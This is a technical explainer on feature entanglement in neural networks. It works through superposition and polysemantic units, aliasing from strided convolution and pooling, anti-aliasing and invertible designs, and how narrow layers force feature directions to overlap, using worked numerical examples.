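# Feature entanglement from compression and downsampling in neural networks

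## What it means for features to be entangled

A neural network's internal representation is entangled when distinct properties of the input, such as the pitch and loudness of a note, do not vary independently in it. As a result, anyone who reads or changes one property also reads or changes another. Feature entanglement is common where a network compresses its input, because compression leaves fewer numbers to carry the same properties. It matters most to interpretability research, which tries to work out from a trained network's weights and internal activity what it computes.

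Researchers use "entangled" to describe three conditions with different causes and remedies. Two properties may be mixed in the same numbers without any loss of information. The network may have lost the information that distinguishes them. Or the network may represent more properties than it has dimensions, which works only when few of them are present at once.

### Units, factors and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result and usually passes each result through a non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. The activations of two units are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and those of 512 units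 are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space.

A factor is a property of the input that can vary by itself. A feature is the network's representation of a factor, usually modeled as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's current value. If pitch has the direction (1, 1) and the value 3, it adds (3, 3) to the activations of two units. A decoder is any rule that maps activations back to factor values. A probe is a simple decoder that a researcher trains for one factor.

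The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues consider defining it as any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", or as a property that people can interpret, which would exclude properties nobody understands yet. They lean towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but concede that it is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead require that a feature not decompose into simpler independent factors. Experiments on synthetic inputs avoid most of this difficulty because the experimenter chooses the factors, though whether features count as entangled still depends on that choice.

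### Convolution, stride, pooling and narrow layers

Images and sounds have an order, in space or in time, and convolutional layers preserve it. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes convolution as sliding a small set of weights, the kernel, along the input. At each position, the layer multiplies each kernel weight by the input number beneath it and adds up the products. For example, the input 3, 5, 4, 4 and the kernel (1, 1) give the output 8, 9, 8. A second kernel would produce a second output sequence, and each such sequence is called a channel. Channels serve as the units of a convolutional layer.

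The stride is the step between successive kernel positions. With a stride of 2, the same kernel gives only 8, 8, because the layer skips the middle position. Dumoulin and Visin point out that this is equivalent to running the kernel at every position and keeping every other output, so striding is a form of downsampling, which means reducing the number of positions or time steps. For an input of length i, a kernel of length k, a stride s and p zeros of padding at each end, the output has length ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. Strides multiply through a network, so three layers of stride 4 keep about one position in 64. The receptive field, the stretch of input that can influence one activation, also grows from layer to layer.

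Pooling also slides a window along the input, but it replaces the numbers in the window with their average or maximum. Average pooling over pairs turns 3, 5, 4, 4 into 4, 4, and max pooling turns it into 5, 4. Some of this loss of information is intentional, since pooling makes a network insensitive to small shifts of the input.

A bottleneck is a layer with fewer dimensions than the number of features passing through it, regardless of the number of positions. Many networks combine bottlenecks with downsampling. An encoder shrinks the input to a compact representation, called the latent, and passes it to the rest of the model, often a second network that reconstructs the input.

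### Mixing without loss

Suppose a layer has two units and the input has two factors, a and b. One unit computes a + b and the other computes a − b. For a = 3 and b = 5, the units hold 8 and −2. Neither unit measures a or b alone, but both factors can be recovered from the pair, since half the sum of the units is a and half their difference is b.

Editing the activations also shows the entanglement. Raising the first unit from 8 to 10 while leaving the second alone changes both factors, giving a = 4 and b = 6. Changing a alone requires moving both units by the same amount, along the direction (1, 1). The direction for b is (1, −1), at a right angle to it. Up to scale and a flip of sign, the layer has only rotated the two factors by 45 degrees from the unit axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use such a rotation to show that every neuron can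 respond to both features without any loss of information.

The directions need not be at right angles. For example, units a + b and a + 2b also determine both factors. But when the directions are nearly parallel, recovering the factors requires precise values. With units a + b and a + 1.01b, b is 100 times the difference between the units, so an error of 0.01 in one unit changes the estimate of b by 1. This kind of mixing loses no information when the values are exact, but it is close to a loss in a network that rounds its values or adds noise to them.

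Trained networks can mix features across neurons without losing information about them. *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) examined the half of an audio model that turns latents back into sound. On synthetic tones, the average absolute correlation between a single neuron and pitch was 0.45, while a linear probe that used neurons jointly reached an R² of 0.99. (R² is the share of the variation in pitch that the probe explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) However, 0.45 is an average over neurons, so a few may still track pitch closely.

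### Loss

Without the second unit, the remaining unit still computes a + b, so it outputs 8 for both (3, 5) and (4, 4). No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, because it receives the same number for both. The same thing happened above when the kernel (1, 1) with stride 2 turned 3, 5, 4, 4 into 8, 8.

An encoder is injective if it always gives different inputs different representations. *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (Cosme-Clifford, 2026) uses the term "injectivity failure" for cases where an encoder merges distinct frequencies. This is an effect of downsampling, known in signal processing as aliasing, and the paper treats it as irreversible. In "separability failure", by contrast, the components remain present but nothing downstream can access them independently. Injectivity failure corresponds roughly to loss, and separability failure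 to mixing.

Stride and number of units don't by themselves determine whether an operation loses information. A convolution with stride 2 loses nothing if it has two channels, one that copies the first number of each pair and one that copies the second. The range of possible inputs also matters. If b always equals a + 2, the sum 8 can only mean (3, 5). If both factors are whole digits from 0 to 9, a single unit can hold both as 10a + b, which gives 35 for (3, 5) and 44 for (4, 4). More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that finite width constrains nothing unless one also specifies how precisely a unit can hold a number. The digit encoding needs a non-linear decoder and a unit accurate to within 0.5 over a range of 100, conditions that are hard to meet in a trained network with real-valued factors.

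### Overlap

The third condition appears when features outnumber dimensions and the network gives each one a direction anyway. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so three features must overlap. Suppose their directions each have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activations onto one feature's direction then gives that feature's value minus half the value of each of the other two. The contribution from the other two features is called interference.

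A ReLU after the readings removes the interference if it is negative, and in this arrangement it is always negative or zero as long as the features themselves are never negative. The outcome depends on how many are active:

| Feature values | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 4, −2, −2 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 3, 0, −3 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its recovery is exact. When two are active, the larger is recovered as too small and the smaller is recovered as zero. When three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activations match those of an empty input. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

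In the middle row, by contrast, the failure comes from the decoder. If at most two features are ever active, each point in the plane lies either between exactly one pair of directions or along a single direction, so a decoder that first finds the pair and then solves for the two values recovers 4 and 2. If all three features can be active, this decoder also fails, and the loss is irreparable because 5, 3, 1 produces the same activations as 4, 2, 0. Whether features can be recovered from a given set of directions therefore depends on both the inputs and the decoder.

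How well entangled features can be recovered therefore depends heavily on sparsity, the tendency of each feature to be absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, in which a single unit holds the difference between two on-or-off features. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder errs only when both are on, and its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 when p is 1%, 0.57 at 30% and zero at 50%. The best linear decoder has an R² of exactly 0.5 at every p, so the ReLU decoder is better only when p is below 1/3.

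In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features in such a layer as being in superposition if each feature's direction has a non-zero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and one decoder can recover every feature in the set to within a stated error. The paper also shows that interference between features can help when they tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do in text, because the presence of one is evidence for the other.

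Feature overlap and aliasing are related. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) observe in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that when there are many quantities to determine and few measurements, more than one set of values will fit the same measurements. This applies both to features in a layer and to waves in a sampled signal.

### Polysemantic units do not prove superposition

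A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Black and colleagues show one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Such units are easy to find, but counting them may not be a reliable way to measure superposition.

Superposition implies polysemanticity, but the reverse does not hold. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that if a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must represent several features. It adds that a layer may also have no more features than dimensions and represent them in a rotated basis, which makes units polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two units compute a + b and a − b, both are polysemantic, but the features a and b are at right angles in two dimensions, so they are not in superposition.

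Training can leave features rotated relative to the units because, in some layers, nothing favours the unit axes. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could multiply a word embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word, by any invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next layer's weights. The model would behave identically, but its units would be different. An activation function such as ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. The layer then has what they call a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

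The task itself may call for mixed units. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a research post, describes a small network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution is to square x + y and x − y, then take a quarter of the difference. For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find units that respond to both and may suspect superposition, although the problem has only two dimensions. But x + y and x − y could equally be considered the real features. Bereska and Gavves list another possible cause, noise during training, which can spread one feature redundantly over several neurons.

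Superposition may still be common. The post gives no demonstrated case of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author expects superposition to account for a substantial fraction of what researchers observe. But counting polysemantic units cannot distinguish a rotation from a shortage of dimensions.

### What each condition allows a researcher to recover

For interpretability, the practical difference between mixing, loss and overlap is how each can be remedied. A change of basis (a new set of axes for the same activation space) undoes mixing without retraining. It can't undo loss, because the information is gone before any new axes can apply, so the only repair is to change the network upstream or supply the missing information from elsewhere. With overlap, no rotation can give each of three features in a plane its own axis, but a decoder suited to sparse features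 may still read them. Even then, editing one feature can change the reading of another. If the second feature is active at 2, adding 4 units of the first drops the reading of the second to zero, as in the middle row of the table.

A poor probe result is not enough to determine why a feature was hard to recover. In *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, a linear probe for pitch reached an R² of only 0.27 on natural audio, and a non-linear probe reached 0.38. The gain shows that some of the information was present in a form that the linear probe could not use. The remaining error could come from lost information, overlap between features that neither probe resolved, or pitch labels that are less reliable for real recordings than for synthetic tones.

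Two questions therefore need evidence from actual networks. The first is which of the three conditions (mixing, loss and overlap) each operation produces, since striding, pooling and narrowing all reduce the number of values available, but along different dimensions. The second is which of these conditions shrinks as models grow. A larger model may have wider layers, more layers or longer kernels, and there is no reason to expect these changes to affect all three conditions in the same way.

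## How striding and pooling fold distinct signals together

Striding and pooling shorten a signal, so some different inputs produce identical outputs. Signal processing theory describes exactly which inputs merge in a single channel. A network with several channels can often combine them to recover information that it can't recover from one.

### What keeping every s-th sample does to a spectrum

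Any finite signal is a sum of waves. Its spectrum lists how strong each wave is and where in its cycle it starts. For a signal x of N samples, the discrete Fourier transform gives the spectrum as

X[k] = Σₙ x[n] e^(−2πikn/N),

where X[k] is a complex number describing the wave that completes k cycles over the N samples.

A stride of s keeps samples 0, s, 2s and so on. Setting all the other samples to zero and then deleting the zeros has the same result. The first step amounts to multiplying the signal by a comb, a sequence that is 1 at multiples of s and 0 elsewhere. The comb is itself an average of s waves. For s = 2 it is (1 + (−1)ⁿ)/2, which alternates between 1 and 0. Multiplying a signal by a wave shifts its spectrum, so multiplying it by the comb gives the average of s shifted copies of the spectrum. Deleting the zeros only shortens the signal. The output y therefore has the spectrum

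Y[k] = (1/s) · (X[k] + X[k + N/s] + … + X[k + (s − 1)N/s])

for k from 0 to N/s − 1. Each output frequency holds the sum of s input frequencies, scaled by 1/s.

The signal 3, 5, 4, 4 has the spectrum 16, −1 − i, −2, −1 + i. Keeping every second sample leaves 3, 4, with the spectrum 7, −1. The formula gives the same values, since (16 − 2)/2 = 7 and the two complex terms average to −1. The signal 3, 4, 4, 3 has 14 and 0 in place of 16 and −2, and it also leaves 3, 4. Both pairs sum to 14, and the first output term depends only on that sum, so the original pair can't be recovered from the output.

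Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025) use this identity to analyze strided convolutions in *Aliasing in Convnets*. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) gives the version for images, where downsampling by r in both directions sums r² input frequencies into each output frequency. Halving an image's height and width therefore cuts the number of distinguishable frequencies by a factor of four.

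For real-valued signals, the folding also includes a reflection. Keeping every second sample of a recording with 1,000 samples per second leaves 500 per second. Between two remaining samples, a 300 Hz tone advances by 0.6 of a cycle and a 200 Hz tone by 0.4. Going forward by 0.6 of a cycle ends at the same point as going back by 0.4, and a cosine has the same value in both directions, so the two tones produce identical samples. A sine also reflects, but with its sign reversed. A frequency just above half the new rate reflects to the same distance below it, so 300 Hz, which is 50 Hz above 250 Hz, appears at 200 Hz. With a stride of 4, the new rate is 250 Hz, and tones at 50, 200, 300 and 450 Hz all appear at 50 Hz.

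The Nyquist frequency is half the new sampling rate. According to the sampling theorem, if the input contains only frequencies below it, downsampling loses nothing because the shifted copies of the input's spectrum do not overlap.

### Striding, max pooling and average pooling on the same inputs

The fastest wave that a sampled signal can hold alternates at every step. Under downsampling by 2, it folds onto frequency zero, the constant signal. The table compares a stride of 2 without any filter, max pooling over pairs and average pooling over pairs:

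| Input | Stride 2 | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Striding and max pooling give identical outputs for the first two rows. Average pooling distinguishes them only by erasing the alternation in the second row, so that row gives the same output as an empty input.

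Striding generally discards whatever lies at the skipped positions. Average pooling keeps the sum of each window and discards all differences within it. The same loss occurs when a researcher averages activations over time before training a probe. Max pooling keeps only the largest value and discards its position, so the pairs (3, 5), (5, 3) and (1, 5) all become 5. Because max pooling is not linear and the values it drops depend on the input, no fixed set of frequencies describes its loss.

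Both kinds of pooling slide a window one step at a time, then keep only every s-th result. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) traces pooling's dependence on position to the second operation. In its example, max pooling turns the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … into 1, 3, …, but shifting the input by one step gives 2, 4, …, which is not a shifted copy of the first output. A layer is shift-equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, and shift-invariant if the output does not change. Unstrided convolutions are shift-equivariant, apart from edge effects.

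*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists ReLU and the max operation as possible sources of aliasing besides subsampling. Both are non-linear, and a non-linear function can create high frequencies that its input didn't contain. Unstrided convolutions and batch normalization, which rescales activations, do not cause aliasing.

### Filtering before downsampling

The standard remedy is a low-pass filter, most simply a blur, which weakens high frequencies before they can fold. The next table gives the fraction of a wave's amplitude that remains after each of three common blur kernels. At a downsampling factor of 2, the wave with 3/8 of a cycle per sample folds onto the one with 1/8.

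| Kernel | Remaining at 1/8 cycle per sample | Remaining at 3/8 cycle per sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1)/2 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| (1, 2, 1)/4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The first kernel, average pooling, still lets through over a third of the unwanted wave. The third kernel removes nearly all of it, but also removes more than a quarter of the wave that downsampling would have preserved.

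A convolutional layer could learn such a kernel, since a blur is one choice of weights. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) considers this plausible if the kernel covers enough positions. But many image networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and where the network downsamples, these often use a kernel of size 1 with a stride of 2. This kernel covers only one position, so it cannot blur, and the samples it skips do not reach its output.

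*Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) tested the effect by blurring the input to three such skip connections and retraining. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower photographs, this raised the accuracy of a network with fixed spatial filters from 72.40% to 80.66%. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet18, which learns its filters, did not change significantly. The paper attributes the difference to the learned 3 × 3 filters on ResNet18's main path, which often capture what the skip connections miss.

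Training also does not necessarily favour a blur where one is possible. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, started with fixed blur kernels and then let training adjust them. Accuracy held, but with the five-weight kernel, the network's predictions agreed on only 97.3% of pairs of shifted images, down from 98.4% when the kernel stayed fixed. The training objective rewards correct answers on the training images, which a network can give even if its layers alias.

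### What experiments on image networks found

Most of the evidence on trained networks comes from image classifiers between 2018 and 2023. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured how often a one-pixel change alters the top prediction. They tested six trained networks on 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Three of their four tests shifted the image by one pixel, and the fourth changed its size instead. In the crop test, they moved the crop window by one pixel. In the black-background test, they shrank the image until its shorter side had 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels and moved it by one pixel. One trained copy of ResNet50 changed its prediction for 14% of images in the crop test and 29% in the black-background test. Another copy, from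 a different software library, changed its prediction for 6% and 20%. Both copies were unstable, but the degree of instability evidently depends on details of training as well as on strides.

Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on intermediate layers. With the earliest layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Both strides and non-linear functions accumulate with depth, so this result does not isolate the cause. They isolated it better in a smaller experiment, training similar networks with and without subsampling on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images. Both reached about 80% accuracy, and the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts.

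Zhang's remedy was to add a blur before the subsampling step of each strided operation. Max pooling, for example, becomes a max at every position, then a blur, then subsampling. In his example, ordinary max pooling turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but gives 1, 1, 1, 1 if the signal shifts by one step. Adding a blur with the kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 changes these outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one, which are much closer together.

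He then trained standard networks on ImageNet with and without the blur. Consistency here is the share of image pairs, identical except for a shift, that receive the same class:

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.16% | 89.20% |
| ResNet50 with five-weight blur | 77.04% | 91.31% |
| ResNet101 | 77.37% | 89.81% |
| ResNet101 with five-weight blur | 77.92% | 91.74% |

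The blur has no learned parameters, yet it improved ResNet50's consistency by 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers improved it by only 0.6. The downsampling method therefore affected this symptom of aliasing more than the parameter count did. Accuracy also rose in every architecture Zhang tested on ImageNet, which he had not expected because blurring removes information. He interprets the blur as regularization, a constraint that helps a network generalize. The blurred ResNet50 was also more stable under other disturbances, such as noise and rotation.

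In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found a smaller benefit. When they shrank the images and embedded them in a larger frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time. To explain this, they give an example in which blurring and subsampling a single spike produces 0, 4, 4, 0, while the same spike moved by one position produces 1, 6, 1, 0. Both sum to 8, so a network that adds up its final activations would treat the two inputs alike. But if the next unit subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the first becomes all zeros while the second keeps a positive value. The blur prevents aliasing at that layer, but the ReLU makes the output depend on position again. They also found that networks were much more stable on images that resembled their training images, with or without the blur, so aliasing is only part of the explanation.

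#### Aliasing inside networks that perform well

These experiments measure outputs. Ribeiro and Schön looked for aliasing in the layers themselves by comparing the spectrum of each channel just before and just after every subsampling step. They called a component "aliased" if its content came from one folded frequency and "aliased-tangled" if several frequencies contributed substantially to the sum. Anyone who knows where a single folded frequency came from can recover it, but a sum of several is much harder to separate.

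In a ResNet34 trained on ImageNet, roughly half of all frequency components were aliased, and most of those were tangled. The proportion was almost the same for images the network classified correctly and images it got wrong, so aliasing did little to explain which images a given network would misclassify. This does not contradict Zhang, who compared networks trained with and without a blur.

Ribeiro and Schön also tested whether a network can distinguish frequencies despite aliasing. They generated 32 × 32 wave patterns in 400 frequency combinations, added noise, and trained networks to identify the combination. A ResNet20 with two rounds of downsampling reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 0.25% by chance, although more than half of its internal frequency components were aliased. As the noise increased, adding channels improved accuracy, but adding layers did not and sometimes reduced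 it.

They hypothesize that the channels fold the input in different ways and that later layers combine them. The task is also easier than it may appear because, apart from the noise, two frequencies and two starting points determine each image. A network can therefore discard most of the 1,024 pixel values and still identify the pattern. The result shows that a network can tell frequencies apart despite aliasing in single channels, but not that the layers preserve every signal.

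#### Learned pooling and noise

Networks can learn to pool even when their architecture does not require it. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, examined the kernels of VGG11, an image classifier, before and after training. On CIFAR-10, the kernels in layers 2 to 6 became mostly low-frequency, close to a local average. On ImageNet, this happened in every layer but the first. Training can produce something like a low-pass filter, though the averaging also helps classification by discarding the exact position of each feature.

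They then tested how much of the insensitivity to small deformations comes from such averaging by randomly rewiring the connections between channels. This leaves each kernel intact but destroys anything that depends on combining particular channels. If spatial averaging were the whole explanation, rewiring would not change the insensitivity, and if it played no part, the insensitivity would stop growing from layer to layer. The result was between the two, so both spatial averaging and the combination of particular channels contribute.

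The same networks became more sensitive to random noise as they trained. Tomasini and colleagues attribute this to ReLU followed by pooling. Suppose 100 positions each receive noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum is typically within about 10 of zero, because positives and negatives mostly cancel. ReLU sets the −1 values to zero, which leaves a sum of about 50. Pooling adds this to the signal, and the two can't be separated using the pooled number alone. In the 2023 journal version, Tomasini, Petrini and Cagnetta report that replacing ReLU with tanh, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically, drastically reduces the sensitivity.

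They also derived how stride affects sensitivity in simple networks that classify images by the distance between two bright pixels, or by whether the pixels share a patch. Let A be the effective receptive field, the width over which one input pixel spreads. Without strides, sensitivity to small displacements falls as 1/A². With a stride equal to the kernel length, it falls only as 1/A, because a displacement has no effect unless it moves a pixel across the border between patches, where it has its full effect. In both cases, sensitivity to noise grows in proportion to A. However, A grows exponentially with depth in the strided network and only as the square root of depth in the other, so the strided network reaches low sensitivity to displacements in far fewer layers. The comparison is less direct because the two networks learned different tasks.

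### What filtering costs, and what newer methods do instead

A low-pass filter keeps high frequencies from being confused with low ones by removing the high ones, which also removes fine detail in edges and textures. Zhang measured this effect in a network that draws building facades from a labelled layout. A five-weight blur made the output more stable under shifts, raising the similarity between outputs from 29.0 to 34.4 decibels. But total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, fell from 7.48 to 6.28, compared with 7.80 for real facades. Stronger filters made the images visibly too smooth. The harm was smaller in classification. On CIFAR-10, the strongest blur lowered the accuracy of a network trained on shifted images by 0.6 points on shifted test images, while raising its consistency from 96.6% to 98.8%.

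In some inputs, the important information is in the fine detail. *Layerwise Tunable Lifting Scheme for the Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) shows a photograph of a cracked surface in which most of the cracks disappear when only the low-frequency part is kept.

Choosing samples more carefully is one way to avoid this drawback. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced adaptive polyphase sampling, which, when downsampling by 2, compares the samples at even positions with those at odd positions and keeps, for example, the set with the larger sum of squares. In Zhang's illustration, the candidates are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and the method picks the second however the signal has moved. Images have four candidates, which *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) depicts as four masks over the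 pixel grid.

This gives exact shift invariance without a blur, but the network still discards the other candidates and any information found only in them. The consistency scores above measure only shift invariance, not how much information is preserved. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) points out that adaptive sampling does not itself deal with aliasing, and that the blur filters often added to it can smooth away useful detail. It proposes a downsampling step built from a fixed family of polynomials, with no learned parameters.

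Some recent methods still filter out high frequencies. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) either cuts them off directly in the spectrum or applies a blur like Zhang's. Other methods try to keep the high frequencies in a different form. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) shifts them to lower frequencies before downsampling. It finds that networks that assign a class to every pixel tend to be less accurate where more of the signal's power lies above the Nyquist frequency. *FVAR* (2025), on image generation, splits a downsampled image into a clean low-frequency part and a residual that contains the folded frequencies, and uses the residual as evidence about edges and textures. Folded content can therefore be useful if the network has something to compare it with.

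### Recovering a signal from several folded channels

With a second channel, the same downsampling may lose nothing. In the simplest case, the Haar pair, one channel stores half the sum of each pair of samples and the other stores half the difference. For 3, 5, 4, 4, the averages are 4, 4 and the half-differences are −1, 0. Adding each half-difference to its average recovers the first sample of each pair, 3 and 4, and subtracting it recovers the second, 5 and 4.

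Each channel still aliases on its own. But the two channels give different weights to the frequencies that fold together, so there are two equations for two unknowns at each output frequency. For the Haar pair, these equations always have a unique solution. The Haar pair is the layer with units a + b and a − b from the previous section, applied to neighbouring samples.

A stride of s combines s input frequencies into each output frequency, so a layer with one input channel needs at least s output channels to separate them. Those channels must also combine the frequencies in linearly independent ways. Kernels of size 1 can't do this at any stride above 1, because all the channels read the same samples.

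Signal processing has several constructions that meet the condition:

- **Space-to-depth rearrangement** sends each sampling offset to its own channel, like the pair of copying channels in the previous section. For images, every 2 × 2 block of pixels becomes four channels at one position.
- **Perfect-reconstruction filter banks** are sets of filters whose downsampled outputs together determine the input. The Haar pair is the shortest useful example, and researchers have studied such banks intensively since the 1980s.
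- **Papoulis's sampling theorem**, which Athanasios Papoulis published in 1977, extends the idea to continuous signals. If a signal contains no frequencies above some limit, the outputs of m suitably different filters determine it even when each is sampled at only 1/m of the usual rate. Sampling both a signal and its slope at half the usual rate is one example.

Haider and colleagues apply this theory to the linear part of a strided convolutional layer. They compare the energy of the input, the sum of its squared values, with the total energy of all output channels. The layer is injective exactly when there are positive constants A and B such that

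A · (input energy) ≤ (output energy) ≤ B · (input energy)

for every input. If A were zero, some non-zero signal would produce no output at all, and adding it to any other input would change nothing. When A is tiny compared with B, recovery is possible in principle but very sensitive to errors, like the nearly parallel directions in the previous section. The Haar pair is an ideal case with A = B = 1/2. The energy of 3, 5, 4, 4 is 66 and that of its two channels is 33.

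A equals B exactly when the layer treats all frequencies equally and the aliasing terms cancel. Each of these terms is a sum over all channels, so it can be zero even though every channel aliases. Analyzing one channel's spectrum can't detect this cancellation. This limitation also matters for audio encoders, where Cosme-Clifford looks for merged frequencies in each latent channel separately.

Haider and colleagues also calculated the aliasing terms for random kernels, the usual state of a layer before training. With one input channel, M output channels and suitable scaling, the terms average to zero if the kernel length is a multiple of the stride, and their variance lies between 1/M and 2/M, which is 0.125 to 0.25 for 8 channels and about 0.004 to 0.008 for 256. Adding channels therefore lowers these bounds, while lengthening the kernels adds parameters without changing them. This fits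 Ribeiro and Schön's observation that extra channels helped and extra layers did not, although they observed trained layers rather than untrained ones. Haider and colleagues also showed that a layer can learn to make A equal to B almost exactly, but they did not test this while training a large network.

A layer with C input channels and a stride of s in one direction needs at least C · s output channels to preserve every possible input. An image layer with a stride of 2 in both directions needs 4C. Many ResNets only double their channels at such a step, which halves the number of values, so no choice of weights can keep all possible activations distinct. The step may still preserve the activations that occur in practice if they vary in fewer dimensions than they have values.

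The other limit is the non-linear function that follows. A ReLU turns the Haar difference −1 into 0, so the pair (3, 5) becomes indistinguishable from (4, 4). Keeping the sign would require another channel for the opposite difference.

Invertible networks avoid both limits by design. *i-RevNet* (2018) downsamples by rearranging values, as in the space-to-depth operation, and computes its features in blocks that are always reversible. Each block splits the activations into two parts and adds a function of one part to the other. If the parts are 3 and 5 and the function squares the 5, the block outputs 28 and 5. The 5 is unchanged, so subtracting its square from 28 recovers the 3. The function does not have to be invertible, so it can contain ReLUs. *i-RevNet* compares this design to lifting, a way of computing wavelet transforms. The 2026 tunable scheme also uses lifting to keep both the low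 and high frequencies recoverable.

*PIE* (2021), a later paper on nearly invertible encoders, takes i-RevNet as evidence that a network does not have to lose information to generalize well on complicated problems. Invertibility does not make the features separable, though, since a reversible network can mix its inputs as thoroughly as any other. *PIE* also notes that i-RevNet does not compress its data. Each reduction in positions comes with a matching increase in channels, so the network holds as many numbers after downsampling as before. An encoder that has to produce a small latent can't add enough channels to offset every reduction in positions, so some of its layers must have fewer dimensions than the input.

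## How a narrow layer makes features share directions

Downsampling reduces the number of positions, while a narrow layer limits how many numbers the network can hold at each position. If a network needs d features but a layer has only m < d dimensions, the layer must drop some features or give them overlapping directions. Which happens in training depends mainly on how often features are active together, how much each one matters to the task and what kind of decoder follows.

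### Why sparse features change the problem

The simplest model of a bottleneck is

h = Wf,

where f is the list of d feature values, h is the list of m activations and W is a matrix with m rows and d columns. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. In a convolutional layer, h holds the channels at one position.

W has more columns than rows, so some non-zero list n satisfies Wn = 0. Adding n to f leaves h unchanged, so no decoder can recover every possible f. For the three directions at 120 degrees in the first section, n is (1, 1, 1), which is why 4, 2, 0 and 5, 3, 1 gave the same activations.

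A linear decoder multiplies h by another matrix, so its output can vary in at most m dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the total squared error is at least σ²(d − m). Storing m features exactly and dropping the rest gives the same error, so a linear decoder gains nothing from overlap when the features matter equally. With three directions in a plane, projecting onto each direction gives an error of 1.5σ². Multiplying the projections by 2/3 lowers the error to σ², the same as dropping one feature.

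Sparsity helps because it rules out most of the inputs that could produce the same h. Suppose at most k features are active at once. Two such inputs differ in at most 2k features, so they can produce the same h only if some combination of at most 2k directions, with nonzero weights, sums to zero. If no such combination exists, each h comes from at most one sparse input. In the plane, no two of the three directions cancel, so when a single feature is active, h determines which one it is and its value.

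### How little the directions can overlap

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their inner product. The Welch bound limits how small the largest overlap can be:

max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

The proof starts from the d × d matrix WᵀW, which contains every inner product. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to d, and at most m of them are non-zero. If m numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at least m(d/m)² = d²/m. This is also the sum of the squares of all the matrix entries. Subtracting d for the diagonal shows that the squares of the d(d − 1) other entries sum to at least d(d − m)/m. Their average is therefore at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), and so is the largest of these squares.

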